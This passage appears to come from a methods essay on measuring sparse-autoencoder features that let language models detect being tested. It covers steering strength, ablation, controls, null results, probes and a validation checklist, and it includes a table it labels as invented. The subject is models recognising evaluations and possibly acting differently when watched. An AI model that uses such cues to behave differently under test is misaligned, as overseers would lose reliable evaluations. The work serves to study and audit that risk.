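Researchers also need to measure the effect inside and outside the context. Suppose steering with a feature raises refusals by 20 percentage points in tests and 5 points in chats, while the controls raise them by 3 points in tests and 2 in chats. The effect specific to tests is (20 − 3) − (5 − 2) = 14 points.

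This comparison works for steering but can be misleading for ablation. If a feature never fires in chats, ablating it there changes nothing, so the lack of an effect adds no evidence beyond the specificity score. A more useful check for ablation is whether other abilities in the same tests, such as answering the questions correctly, stay intact.

Duan suggests two further measures of side effects. Stability is how consistently steering changes the model's output in the same direction across different texts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the output. Duan could partly predict both from statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary. But when he used the predictions to choose new features, the chosen features were better on both measures only in GPT-2.

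Duan steered every feature with the same strength, α = 1, which could be a large change for one feature and a tiny one for another. It is better to set the strength relative to the feature's usual activation and try several values. The invented results below are for steering towards a test feature in ordinary chats.

| Strength, as a multiple of usual activation | Mentions of a test, flagged feature | Mentions of a test, matched controls | Incoherent answers, flagged feature |
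|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| 8 | 30% | 24% | 45% |

At one and two times the usual activation, the effect grows while the controls barely change. At eight times, the controls produce almost as large an effect, so the high rate mostly reflects damage to the model. Reporting only the largest effect would therefore mean reporting the least informative row. Li preferred ablation because it doesn't require choosing a strength, but ablation can't show what happens when a feature is active where it is normally absent.

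### Effects, labels and null results

A well-controlled effect shows that the feature's direction can influence the behaviour, but not that its label is right. For example, someone who read the texts on which the "short" feature fires would label it as a feature for that word and wouldn't expect it to carry information about first letters. If they saw only the ablation, they might label it "starts with S", although it doesn't fire on most words that start with S.

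The same ambiguity affects the Claude audits, where suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content may have made the model less suspicious in general. Testing a feature's label requires changing the input, as Verma and colleagues did when they romanised Hindi. For a feature labelled as detecting tests, researchers could keep the task and format the same and change only the evidence that someone is testing the model.

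A null result is also hard to interpret. The model may represent tests in several features that can substitute for one another, as the two French features seemed to in the study by Deng and colleagues. Absorption can also produce a null result, because switching off a general test feature does nothing on a benchmark where a narrower feature has replaced it.

The effect may also be too rare to detect if the feature, like feature B from the first section, fires in only a few tests. Researchers should first look only at the documents where the feature fires. If nothing changes there, they can ablate the whole group of related features, or remove the direction found by a probe. If that has no effect either, and the sample was large enough to detect one, there is much stronger evidence that the feature doesn't play an important role.

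### Single features, probes and mean differences

If the aim is only to detect a context, a linear probe often works better than a single feature. A probe can use every dimension of the activation and learns its weights from labelled examples. On the first-letter task, none of the dictionary features that Chanin and colleagues tested did as well as a probe. On SynthSAEBench, probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best dictionaries. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the probes covered the 4,096 most frequent true features, while the dictionaries were scored on whichever true features they matched best.

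The probes also had perfect labels. With real tests, a probe can use any difference between two sets of prompts, including the words that separated the SAD prompts almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders learn without these labels, but a search through 131,072 features can still find one that happens to track the format.

A mean-difference direction needs no training, but it mixes everything that differs between tests and chats. Suppose benchmark format is present in 90 percent of tests and 5 percent of chats, and test-awareness is present in 30 percent of tests and 4 percent of chats. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions and equal strengths, format contributes 0.85 to the difference and awareness contributes 0.26. The resulting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with format and 0.29 with awareness.

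The studies of test-awareness showed that such directions can separate benchmarks from chats and still fail within a single dataset. A single feature can work very well if the dictionary has a suitable one, as OpenAI's toxic persona feature did for persona jailbreaks.

A fair comparison would give all the methods the same training documents and test them on the same whole datasets, at the same false alarm rate. It should include a word-count classifier and small groups of features. If a probe clearly beats the best feature, the dictionary has probably missed something useful or split it across several features. Features are still useful even then, because researchers can read the texts they fire on and form a hypothesis about what the probe detects.

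### A checklist from sampling to intervention

1. Define the context, and collect several independent datasets inside and outside it, with matching topics, formats and lengths.
2. Fix the firing threshold, pooling method and minimum number of documents. Check that the ranking survives reasonable changes to them.
3. Score features within each format. Report the firing rates alongside tau, and use Gini or entropy as well when there are more than two contexts.
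4. Test significance at the level of the claim, correct for the whole dictionary, and repeat the search on datasets with artificial labels.
5. Check the candidates on whole datasets that played no part in the search.
6. Look for texts the feature misses and for narrower features that fire on them. Score the group as well as the single feature.
7. Look for the feature in other dictionaries, comparing firing patterns and ablation effects as well as directions.
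8. Compare it as a detector with word counts, a linear probe and a mean-difference direction.
9. Ablate it, and steer with it at several strengths, alongside matched controls. Measure the intended effect, side effects and coherence.
10. Change the input to test the label. After a null result, ablate the related features together before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.
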